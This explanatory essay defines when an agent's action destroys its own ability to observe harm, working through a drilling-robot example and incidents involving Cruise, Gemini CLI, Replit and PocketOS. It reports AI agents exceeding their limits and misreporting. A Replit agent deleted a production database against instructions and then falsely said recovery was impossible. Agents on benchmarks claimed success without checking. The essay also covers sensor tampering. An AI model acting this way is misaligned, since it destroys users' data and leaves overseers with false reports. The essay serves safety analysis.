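# Agents whose own actions destroy their ability to observe consequences

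## Agents, observations and beliefs

An artificial agent learns the results of its actions through some channel, such as a camera, a pressure gauge, or the output of a command run on a company's server. Some actions break the channel. A robot can drive over the cable that carries its camera feed, and a program can delete the log file that would have shown a failure. If the same action also does harm, the harm continues while the agent receives nothing to distinguish it from success. Research on such actions is part of AI safety and draws on older work in operations research and planning about how to make good decisions with only partial information about the world.

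A robot is deciding whether to drill a hole in a wall that may hide a water pipe. It can drill fast, which is worth 12 to the building's owner but cuts power to the leak sensor, or slowly, which is worth 6 and leaves the sensor on. Not drilling is worth 0. At either speed, the robot punctures a pipe with probability 0.1, which covers both the chance that a pipe runs behind the spot and the chance that the bit reaches it. A leak subtracts 10 if the sensor catches it, because someone shuts off the water, and 100 if it is missed, because the water keeps running inside the wall.

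The expected value of an action is its average result over many such walls. With a sensor that misses nothing, the sums are short:

| Action | Value of the hole | Leak sensor | Cost of a leak | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill fast | 12 | dead | 100 | 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 2 |
| Drill slowly | 6 | working | 10 | 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | working | none | 0 |

Slow drilling has the best average, although it does worse than fast drilling, by 6, on the nine walls in ten where the bit hits no pipe. When the bit does hit a pipe, the fast robot ends at −88 and the slow one at −4. A somewhat worse sensor changes little: if it misses 5% of leaks, the average loss from a leak under slow drilling rises from 10 to 14.5, and the expected value of slow drilling falls to 4.55. The sensor would have to miss a third of all leaks before fast drilling did as well.

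The leak is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the agent's stated objective does not include. The robot's task is to drill a hole, and the table includes the plumbing only because it counts the owner's losses. A robot built to value only holes would score fast drilling at 12 and slow drilling at 6. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes several cases of this kind. A self-driving car that minimizes travel time may drive through a puddle at speed and soak people on the sidewalk. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

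Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by several properties, including whether the agent can observe them fully, partly or not at all. They distinguish observing an effect from recognizing that it is bad, since a robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall but have no information that anyone minds. Conversely, the drilling robot's designers may have told it exactly how bad a leak is, but after drilling fast it still cannot tell whether it caused one.

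### The parts of the model

The standard model for an agent in this position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to the attention of AI researchers. A POMDP has six parts, and the drilling robot illustrates each one.

- A state, s, is how the world actually is, whether or not the agent can tell. Here it records whether the pipe leaks and whether the sensor has power.
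- An action, a, is something the agent can choose to do: drill fast, drill slowly, do nothing.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. Drilling turns "no leak" into "leak" with probability 0.1.
- The reward function, R(s, a), gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. For the robot this is the value of the hole less the expected cost of a leak.
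- An observation, o, is what reaches the agent through its sensors, tools or messages. The robot receives either an alarm or silence.
- The observation function, O(s′, a, o), gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. After slow drilling, with the 5% sensor, a leak produces an alarm with probability 0.95 and silence with probability 0.05. After fast drilling every state produces silence.

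"Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Once fast drilling has cut the sensor's power, the sensor stays dead whatever the robot does afterwards, so the state has to include the power supply.

The model has no separate class of actions for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. For example, a robot that rolls forward and crashes may learn that it was in a dead end. Similarly, drilling changes the wall and determines what the robot will be able to hear about the wall. A definition of "destroying" observation has to start from that second effect.

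*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the same scheme to software agents built on large language models. The state includes database contents and the user's preferences, the actions are replies and tool calls, and the observations are the user's messages and the tools' output. For an agent that works across a company's files, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) treats the whole workspace as the state, including service settings, system logs and possibly millions of documents. The agent never sees most of this, because there is too much of it and the agent lacks access to some of it. As with a quiet leak sensor, an empty error log is a good sign only if the service is still writing logs.

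### How silence changes a belief

Since the agent cannot observe the state directly, it works from a belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given what it has done and observed. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that acting on the most likely state alone is insufficient in general, because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account, for instance in deciding whether to stop and consult a map. After either kind of drilling, the drilling robot's most likely state is "no leak", at 90%, and a robot that acted on that alone would ignore a one-in-ten chance of losing 100.

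A new belief b′ follows from the old belief b by a form of Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right is a prediction made before any observation arrives. The factor O weights each predicted state by the probability of the actual observation in that state. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts out certain that nothing leaks, drills, and observes silence. In this calculation, a working sensor misses 5% of leaks and never raises a false alarm.

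| Step | Working sensor: leak | Working sensor: no leak | Dead sensor: leak | Dead sensor: no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of silence | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Divide by the total | 0.55% | 99.45% | 10% | 90% |

Silence from the working sensor lowers the probability of a leak from 10% to about 0.55%, but silence from the dead sensor leaves it at 10% because a dead sensor is silent whether or not the pipe leaks. A robot that drills fast and then interprets the silence using the working sensor's column therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 18.

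The arithmetic in every column of the table is correct, so the error lies in the choice of column. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022) point out in *Beliefs*, a chapter of their textbook on decision making, that a belief update succeeds only if the observation and transition models are accurate. When those models are in doubt, they advise using simpler ones that spread probability more widely, to guard against overconfidence. The robot can do something similar if it is unsure about the power supply. If it gives even odds that the sensor is on, a leak would produce silence with probability 0.525. Silence then lowers its belief in a leak only to about 5.5%, a much smaller drop than if it were certain the sensor was on.

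In the textbook's example of a baby that may be hungry, an action changes what the caregiver can infer from silence without switching anything off. A baby who has just eaten has a 10% chance of being hungry at the next step. According to the web page *Crying Baby*, when the caregiver sings, a hungry baby cries 90% of the time and a sated one never cries. Quiet after singing therefore lowers the chance of hunger from 10% to 1.1%. If the caregiver ignores the baby, a hungry one cries 80% of the time and a sated one 10%, so quiet lowers the chance only to 2.4%.

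Failing to see something can also be strong evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues place a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is a goal it would recognize on arrival. The robot starts with equal belief in each of the other three. It tries twice to move east, with each move working 90% of the time, and sees no goal either time. Its belief that it is in the easternmost cell, just past the goal, rises from 33% to 74%, because if it had started in either of the other two cells, it would probably have reached the goal.

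That inference depends on the robot being able to see the goal when it gets there. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that can detect waiting mail only in the mailroom. Its check there misses waiting mail 8% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. Everywhere else, the check returns "no mail" whether or not mail is waiting. If the robot initially believes there is a 50% chance that mail is waiting, a "no mail" result in the mailroom should lower that probability to about 8%, while the same result in the hallway should leave it at 50%.

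For Boutilier and colleagues, the extreme case is a system in which every observation is the same, so the agent has only its predictive model to go on. The drilling robot is in this position with respect to the pipe once it cuts the power. It can still update its belief, but only by prediction. If it drilled a second hole at the same risk, the “at least one leak” probability would rise to 19%, while the sensor would still give no signal.

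A pedestrian who crosses a road without looking may see no truck coming. Russell and Norvig use this example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, to argue that not having seen a truck doesn't make crossing reasonable, because the risk of an accident is too great when the pedestrian hasn't looked.

### Objectives on states and on observations

An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, and its objective defines what counts as doing well. A designer can make the objective state-based, so that it depends on the actual state of the world, or observation-based, so that it depends on what the agent or its evaluator observes. Suppose the robot drills fast and punctures the pipe. A state-based objective gives 12 − 100 = −88. An objective that subtracts 100 only when the robot receives a leak alarm gives 12 if no alarm arrives.

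Textbooks recommend judging an agent's success by the state of its environment. Russell and Norvig argue that an agent graded on its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Boutilier and colleagues likewise evaluate an agent on the sequence of states it brings about, although the agent can base its choices only on its sequence of observations. An agent can therefore achieve its goal without realizing it, as *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) notes in passing, and it can also fail without realizing it.

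The program or person that computes the score has no direct access to the state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. In one of its models, the reward function takes an observation as its input instead of the state used in the textbook version. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a comparable "observation return function" for human judges. The judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about which good and bad features were present, and adds up their values, weighting each by how strongly the judge believes it was present. A building owner who rewards the robot after glancing at the sensor's log is scoring it this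 way.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to aim at states while having only observations to work with. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then scores what the model implies about the environment. His illustration is domestic. His dogs were out of sight, he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them he believed they were resting and reasonably happy. What he valued was the dogs' condition, and the quiet served only as evidence about it. (It is decent evidence if he would have heard a fight.)

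A POMDP computes the agent's expected reward by averaging the state-based reward over its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks strange, as if the agent were "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so the average is the true expected reward. This holds for a drilling robot whose model includes the power cut. After fast drilling and silence, the robot values its work at 2. If the model omits the power cut, the robot values its work at about 11.4, even though its objective is defined on states. The choice between defining an objective on states and defining it on beliefs will matter wherever an agent's own actions affect what it observes.

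## What it means for an action to destroy observation

When the robot drills fast, it receives no alarm whether or not the pipe leaks. If it had drilled slowly, it would have received an alarm for a leak. The definition is based on this kind of comparison between the action an agent takes and a reference action, which is another action it could have taken.

An action destroys observation of a harm, relative to a reference action, if the observations available after it are strictly less informative about whether the harm occurred than those available after the reference action. Available observations include anything the agent could still find out by looking, such as by opening a log. The comparison also needs a deadline, because a reading that arrives next year doesn't help anyone decide whether to shut off the water tonight.

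Both sets of observations start from what the agent has already seen. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define a similar notion for a person's observations. They acknowledge that it can wrongly count blocking a redundant observation as interference. For example, stopping someone from seeing a computer's Linux version a second time might count, although the person has lost no information.

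### When one stream is less informative than another

The statistician David Blackwell gave "less informative" an exact meaning in the early 1950s. Treat everything that reaches the agent before the deadline as one stream. Stream y is at most as informative as stream x if someone who had x could produce y by adding noise, without knowing whether the harm occurred. Write h for whether it occurred, r for the reference action and a for the action taken. The condition is that a single noise rule G satisfies

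P(y | h, a) = Σₓ G(x, y) P(x | h, r)

both when h is "harm" and when h is "no harm". G(x, y) is the probability of replacing x with y, and it may not depend on h. If such a rule exists and no rule works in the opposite direction, then a destroys observation relative to r.

For the drilling robot, the rule is to replace every alarm with silence, which turns the working sensor's stream into the dead sensor's. The reverse rule would have to turn silence into an alarm only when the pipe leaks, but the dead sensor is silent whether or not it leaks. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for monitoring logs. An operator can degrade a rich log, but a poor log need not support every policy based on the rich one.

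Blackwell's theorem is the reason for using this test. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states it for two information channels. One channel is a noisy version of another exactly when nobody can expect to do better with the first than with the second, whatever the payoffs and prior probabilities. One direction follows because someone with the better channel can always add the noise and then decide as they would have with the worse one. So the verdict on fast drilling would be the same if the loss from a missed leak were 50 instead of 100, or if leaks were twice as common.

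The test is demanding and leaves many pairs of streams unranked. *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2024) gives the example of two instruments, one whose readings are spread evenly within 1/3 of the true value and another whose readings are spread evenly within 1/2 of it. Neither instrument's readings are a noisy version of the other's, even though the first instrument looks plainly better.

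The comparison must also include all of the agent's channels together, because ranking each source separately can go wrong. An encrypted log, for example, is useless alone but fully informative to an agent that holds the key. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) identifies when one source is better than another regardless of what else the agent can consult. At every moment, an agent using the better source must either already know the state or have seen everything the worse source would have shown.

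### How much information an action destroys

Blackwell's test gives a yes, a no or no ranking. For a graded version, one can use mutual information, the average amount by which a stream reduces uncertainty about the harm, in bits. Before any reading arrives, the robot's uncertainty about a leak is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits.

A sensor that misses no leaks removes all uncertainty about whether there is a leak, so its stream after slow drilling carries 0.469 bits of information. The sensor that misses 5% of leaks provides 0.424 bits. After fast drilling, the stream carries 0 bits.

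Adding noise never increases mutual information, but Rauh and colleagues show that a stream with fewer bits can still be the better one for a particular decision. This can happen with leak sensors too. Suppose one sensor misses a third of leaks and never gives a false alarm, while another catches every leak but also goes off at one dry wall in five. The first provides 0.26 bits and the second 0.21. Yet with the first sensor leaks cost the owner 4 per wall on average, and with the second they cost 1. The second sensor is the better buy unless a false alarm costs more than about 17. (Neither stream is a noisy version of the other.)

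Mutual information also shrinks when the harm is rare. If only one hole in a thousand caused a leak, cutting the sensor's power would destroy just 0.011 bits, though the sensor would be just as dead. An alternative is the statistician Lucien Le Cam's notion of deficiency, which *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) describes as measuring by how much Blackwell's ordering fails. Deficiency measures how closely one stream can imitate another in the worst case. A robot with a dead sensor can best imitate a robot with a perfect sensor by sounding an alarm at random half the time. It's then wrong with probability 0.5 whether or not the pipe leaks, so the deficiency is 0.5 however rare leaks are. For rare and severe harms, deficiency seems to me a better warning than the bit count.

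### Four ways to lose sight of a harm

There are four ways an action can reduce what an agent can learn, and they differ in what it would take to restore the agent's ability to observe.

| What happens | Example with the drilling robot | What could restore the view |
|---|---|---|
| The harm moves out of view | Water runs down inside the wall, past the sensor | Looking in the new place |
| The sensor or the access to it fails | The drill cuts the sensor's power | A new sensor, while the water is still there |
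| The evidence disappears | The robot wipes the sensor's log before reading it | Another copy or another trace |
| The agent itself stops | The drill hits the robot's own power supply | A restart, or a different agent |

The first three can leave the agent unable to observe one harm while it remains well informed about others. For example, the robot's camera still shows a neat hole after fast drilling. An agent that stops, by contrast, loses the ability to observe anything at all.

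Software agents can do the same things to themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that disabled its own email client to keep a secret, without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. The forms can also combine. An agent that deletes the server it runs on may, with one command, lose its access, destroy the logs and stop running.

### Similar failures that the definition excludes

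An action can't destroy observation of a harm that was never observable. If a wall has no leak sensor, a robot drilling into it gets no information about the pipe inside whether it drills fast or slowly, so drilling fast destroys no observation. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) calls a system that gives no feedback "non-observable".

According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, how much of a side effect an agent can observe depends mainly on its sensors and its representation of the state. In the drilling case, it also depends on which action the robot takes. They also point out that an agent learning from someone else's feedback may need to observe only the conditions that trigger a side effect. A robot that drilled fast still has a record of where and how it drilled, so it could learn from the feedback of a person who later finds the water.

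In other cases, the agent could observe the harm but doesn't check for it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes agents that receive an error or a timeout even though their command took effect. If they retry without checking, they may carry out the action twice. The paper's remedy is a wrapper that first checks whether the intended result is already in place, which works only because the agent can still observe the outcome.

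*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents have a related habit of reporting success when the system's state shows otherwise. On the agent benchmark tau2-bench, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had a false-success rate of 79%, and in its reasoning traces it rationalized completion instead of verifying it. Rates were 44–52% in settings where only the agent acted, and 3% where an independent process could verify its actions. In these failures, the agent could still observe the outcome but didn't check it. A habit of checking would address them, but it would not help the robot with the dead sensor.

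The definition also covers only the agent's own observations. A robot that hides a leak from the building's owner but still receives the alarm has not destroyed observation in this sense, although it has interfered with what the owner can observe.

Tampering with a measurement to raise a score also differs from destroying observation, since each can happen without the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines measurement tampering as interference with the sensors or data collection that measure a system's performance, and *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes its result as an illusion of good outcomes. A robot that adds 5 to every reading of its own performance raises its score but loses no information, because it can subtract the 5. Altering a sensor to always return the top score both raises the score and destroys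 observation. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this case self-delusion. The drilling robot can destroy observation without raising its score by cutting its sensor's power.

An action can destroy observation regardless of what the agent intends or believes about its sensors. A robot whose drill trips a circuit by accident loses the same 0.469 bits as one that cuts the wire to avoid bad news. A robot that wrongly assumes the power is still on has also destroyed observation, though its own calculations don't show the loss.

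### Harder examples

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, imagine a humanoid robot that clears a table by throwing the items over its shoulder. Afterward, the robot may no longer know exactly where the items are. They call this an epistemic side effect, meaning an unrequested change in what some agent knows or believes. The result might be ignorance, as with the robot, a false belief, or a harmful true belief, as when someone learns about their own surprise party.

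Whether throwing the plates also destroys observation depends on what the robot can do next. If it can turn around and see the broken plates, it just hasn't checked the harm yet. If the plates went out of an open window and the robot can't leave the room, throwing them destroyed observation compared with stacking them in the sink. This definition is narrower than that of an epistemic side effect because a temporary loss of knowledge isn't enough.

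A household robot that switches off its camera before entering a bathroom destroys observation, relative to leaving the camera on, because it may no longer be able to see what it knocks over. Switching the camera off is still probably right. An action that meets the definition has a downside, but privacy can outweigh it. Since the comparison concerns information about a particular harm, a designer can sometimes preserve that information and protect privacy too. For example, a bump sensor can detect a collision without recording anyone in the bath.

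Whether blinding a sensor for one minute destroys observation depends on how long the agent has to observe the consequences. A leaking pipe keeps leaking, so a working sensor will detect the water when it comes back on. If the agent has an hour, it can learn as much about whether a leak occurred as if the sensor had stayed on, but if it has only thirty seconds, it can learn nothing. Harm that leaves no lasting trace can go permanently undetected if it occurs during that minute.

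Engineers who study fault detection make a similar distinction. De Santis and Di Benedetto (2016), in *Observability and diagnosability of finite state systems*, call a system diagnosable if it is possible to determine that it passed through a faulty state, and they estimate the delay this requires. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) requires detection within a finite number of steps. *Fault Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems under Non-Deterministic Observations with Output Fairness* (2022) gives an example in which a sensor drops readings but never fails permanently, and a single later reading is enough to reveal the fault.

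A brief loss of observation can even be better than permanently poor observation. Renou and Venel compare a source that reveals nothing in the first of two periods and everything in the second with one that immediately gives a clue that is right 7 times in 12, then nothing more. If the agent faces the same choice in both periods and weights them equally, the delayed source is better whatever the payoffs. That result assumes the first choice doesn't affect the second, so it wouldn't cover a minute in which the water does irreparable damage.

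Finally, an action may leave a log that only a third party can read. If that party will answer the agent's questions, the agent can still observe the consequences through those answers and may lose little. If it won't, the agent has destroyed its own ability to observe, but the third party can still respond. Suppose fast drilling cut only the robot's connection to the leak sensor, and a building manager still received every alarm and shut off the water. The robot would learn nothing, but fast drilling would be worth 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 11 on average, more than slow drilling's 5.

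### The choice of reference action

The main objection to the definition is that whether an action counts as destroying observation depends on the reference action, and there may be no obvious choice. Research on penalties for side effects has the same difficulty in choosing a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers as baselines the world as it was at the start, the world if the agent had never acted, and the world if it had done nothing in place of its last action.

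Doing nothing is a bad reference for measuring how much information the drilling robot destroys. If nobody drills, there's no leak to detect, so even a perfect sensor provides 0 bits. Fast drilling also leaves the robot with 0 bits, so by this measure it destroys no information. Judging each step separately makes the problem worse, so it's safer to compare whole plans. A robot could first cut the sensor's power, which hides no leak as long as nobody drills, and then drill, which removes no information because the sensor is already off. Each step would pass the test, even though the robot could no longer detect a leak.

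Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car will probably crash if its driving agent does nothing on a highway. A crash may also wreck the car's cameras, in which case almost any other action looks good for observation compared with doing nothing.

Emmons and colleagues instead require a reference action with the same physical effects. Under their rule, an action interferes with observation only if another action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives a more informative signal. This works well for a suppressed message but badly for a cut cable, because the sensor's power supply is part of the state, so any action that leaves the power on has a different effect. Even under a looser reading, there may be no way to drill fast and keep the sensor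 running. Slow drilling has the same chance of a leak as fast drilling, but the hole is worth 6 less.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defends a similar dependence in the definition of harm. It measures harm against a default action that whoever asks the question must supply, and calls this freedom "a feature rather than a fault". A bystander who doesn't treat a dying patient causes no harm relative to the default of not treating, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment may cause harm by the same inaction, because the doctor's default is to treat. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also takes a default level of welfare as given.

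The same reasoning applies to an example from Emmons and colleagues, in which an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off by default. Leaving logging off destroys nothing if the assistant's job is only to install the software, but if it was instructed to turn logging on first, leaving it off destroys the observation of whether the installation worked. I think this answer is right as far as it goes, but whoever applies the definition has to name the reference and say why it's the relevant one.

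Once an alternative action is named, the definition gives a checkable result, and the check can be repeated against other alternatives. Fast drilling destroys observation relative to slow drilling, and would also do so relative to fast drilling with a battery-powered sensor, if one were available. Where no suitable alternative exists, it is still possible to calculate how much uncertainty about the harm will remain. None remains after doing nothing or after slow drilling with a perfect sensor, while 0.469 bits remain after fast drilling. In a wall that never had a sensor, 0.469 bits would remain at either speed, so this number measures how much uncertainty remains but doesn't show whether the robot's drilling caused it.

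## Three kinds of incident: a collision, a failed file move and deleted backups

In the drilling example, we know what the sensor can detect and when it loses power. Investigators of a real incident have to reconstruct this from logs and video, and they sometimes find that the system had evidence of the harm all along but didn't recognize it.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal, and oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

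Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis, partly redacted, as an attachment to a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline and was more critical of the car's design, but the accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

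The robotaxi's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detected the woman 38 seconds before the car hit her. The software tracked her correctly as a pedestrian until shortly after the Nissan struck her. It then identified her only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then it was reacting to "occupied space" in the road. The car braked because its rules treated an unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, but it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

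The lidar had lost most of its view of the woman before the collision. According to Exponent, it could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. Koopman points out that the car's body blocks the lidar's view of the area closest to it. The software works out where a collision occurred from where it was tracking objects just beforehand, so it placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

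That error determined what the car did next. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting her and set off again about 0.05 seconds later. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car had sent a request for guidance to Cruise's remote staff but didn't wait for an answer. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another.

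From just before the impact until the car finally stopped, 8.8 seconds after it, four sources carried some evidence of where the woman was.

| Source | What it picked up | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, just before impact | One raised leg | Placed her beside the car |
| Left side camera, from impact to final stop | Her feet and lower legs | Detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them |
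| Brakes, 0.23 seconds after impact | The front wheel running over her, which set off the anti-lock system | Kept to the side-impact response |
| Wheel speeds, 3.8 to 5.8 seconds after impact | Wheelspin, then one wheel out of step with the others | Diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped |

Only the lidar had stopped detecting her. The camera, brakes and wheels all provided evidence, but the software failed to recognize what it meant. Koopman argues that the car could have avoided dragging her without a sensor underneath it if the software had recognized her legs in the camera image. The software had apparently never been trained on images of legs sticking out from under the car.

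Such images are scarce. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation, it counted five collisions among 1,113 reports that Cruise had identified as involving a pedestrian conflict. By then, Cruise had recalled its software to change how its cars behaved after a collision, and then gone out of business.

The wheels provided the most direct evidence of the dragging, because the woman's body was holding the car back. According to the law firm's report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the left rear wheel was turning on her leg at a different speed from the other wheels. The mismatch led the car to a wrong diagnosis, which made it stop after 20 feet when it could have continued for up to 100.

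The drilling robot would make the same kind of mistake if its leak alarm went off and its software logged the alarm as a flat battery. The sensor never gives false alarms, so the robot's estimate of the chance of a leak should rise from 10% to 100%. Instead it would stay at 10%, just as it does when the sensor is dead. Replacing the sensor would fix a dead sensor but not a misread alarm, which requires better software.

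#### Whether the car "forgot" her

Exponent found that the car pulled over because it got the pedestrian's position wrong. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so its intermittent identification of the woman made no difference to the response. Even if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian it had hit, it would still have pulled over if it placed her at its side. Koopman writes that the car "in essence" forgot a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away, and The Autopian compares it to a baby too young to understand that hidden objects still exist. Both descriptions fit what the car did, but the cause Exponent found is narrower.

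This makes the rule look worse. Someone at Cruise had decided that a car could move after hitting a pedestrian from the side, which was safe only if the software was right about where the pedestrian was. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and investigated before driving on. That driver would only have needed to realize that they didn't know where the woman was.

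#### Whether the car destroyed observation

Under the definition, the pullover didn't destroy observation. The alternative was to stay put after the first stop, when the woman was already under the car. Either way, the side camera would have shown her legs, and remote staff would have connected within five seconds of the impact. One of them later recalled seeing her thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Pulling over even added evidence, because it made the wheels slip. Staying put would have been better because it would have spared the woman further injuries while people worked out where she was.

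The collision is harder to judge. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had requested the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. But if the car hadn't hit her, there would have been no trapped pedestrian to detect, so comparing the collision with avoiding it has the same flaw as comparing drilling with doing nothing. The collision did leave her outside the lidar's view, which is a case of harm moving out of view. But a camera still showed part of her, so the car lost at most part of its view of her.

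The car also kept a full recording, but Cruise's employees didn't see it for hours. According to Luu's published notes on the law firm's report, the car sent a 3-second clip immediately and a 14-second clip three minutes later, neither of which showed the dragging. Meanwhile, communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote staff's data that the car had moved again. The 45-second video that showed the dragging had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification for more than four hours.

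The company therefore learned what had happened only after a delay. Contractors at the scene had seen a trail of blood on the road the previous evening, so there would have been physical evidence even without the recording. The evidence could not have helped the woman, whom firefighters had already freed, but it could have corrected what Cruise told the public.

### The Gemini file move

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets an AI model run commands on a user's computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside, and offered to create a new folder and move the files there. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the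 folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.

On Windows, when the destination folder doesn't exist, the command for moving a file renames the file to the folder's intended name instead of reporting that the folder is missing. The next file moved gets the same name and overwrites the previous one. With three files, A, B and C, and an intended folder called "new", the sequence would be as follows.

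| Step | What exists afterward | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "new" (fails) | A, B, C | 0 |
| Move A to "new" | B, C, and a file called "new" with A's contents | 0 |
| Move B to "new" | C, and a file called "new" with B's contents | 1 |
| Move C to "new" | A file called "new" with C's contents | 2 |

The mistake was harmless until the second move. A check after the first would have found a file with the wrong name, which the agent could have renamed. Each move after the first destroyed one more file, so a folder of 100 files would have lost 99.

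According to Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, the agent's one check was to list the contents of the original folder. It found no files there and declared that stage of the work complete. But the original folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or been overwritten, so the agent needed to check the destination.

When Gupta couldn't find his files, he asked the agent to undo the move. It tried to retrieve them from the folder that had never existed, and after several failed searches it told him they were gone. In its message, reproduced in *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), the agent suggested that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and said that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty.

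The word "likely" suggests that the agent was guessing, and a model's explanation of its own mistake isn't a log of what happened. The agent only had to read the error message if the command produced one, but it would have had to look for the new folder if the command really had failed silently. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta blames the lack of such a check after writing.

The search restriction could have made the check harder. If the new folder was supposed to be outside the project folder, the agent may have been able to send files to a place that Gupta could inspect but it couldn't. An agent that can write to a folder but not read it can't see the results of anything it writes there, even when nothing goes wrong.

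The evidence comes mainly from Gupta, and Vanlightly notes that the post describing the incident has since been deleted. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to Gupta's bug report and to what it calls a purported record of the full session. The sequence is plausible because the way the move command works explains it without any theory about the model.

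Whether this case meets the definition depends on which harm is considered. The agent could still detect that the files were lost, and eventually did, so for that harm this was a failure to check. The agent's record of its own commands could also still show which files it had tried to move, but the overwritten data could no longer be read. Copying the files would have left the originals in place, even with the destination missing, so moving them destroyed evidence of their contents that copying would have preserved.

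### Deletions that included the backups

An agent that deletes a database will usually notice if it queries the database again, because the query will fail or return nothing. How much it can still learn about the lost data depends on whether another copy exists.

A few days before Gupta lost his files, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, even though he had told it not to change anything. As Vanlightly recounts, the agent then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data. The agent had destroyed the live database, but not the means of finding out what was in it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost data that still existed.

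In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS, together with its backups. The agent detected the data loss, but deleting the backups made it harder to determine exactly what had been lost.

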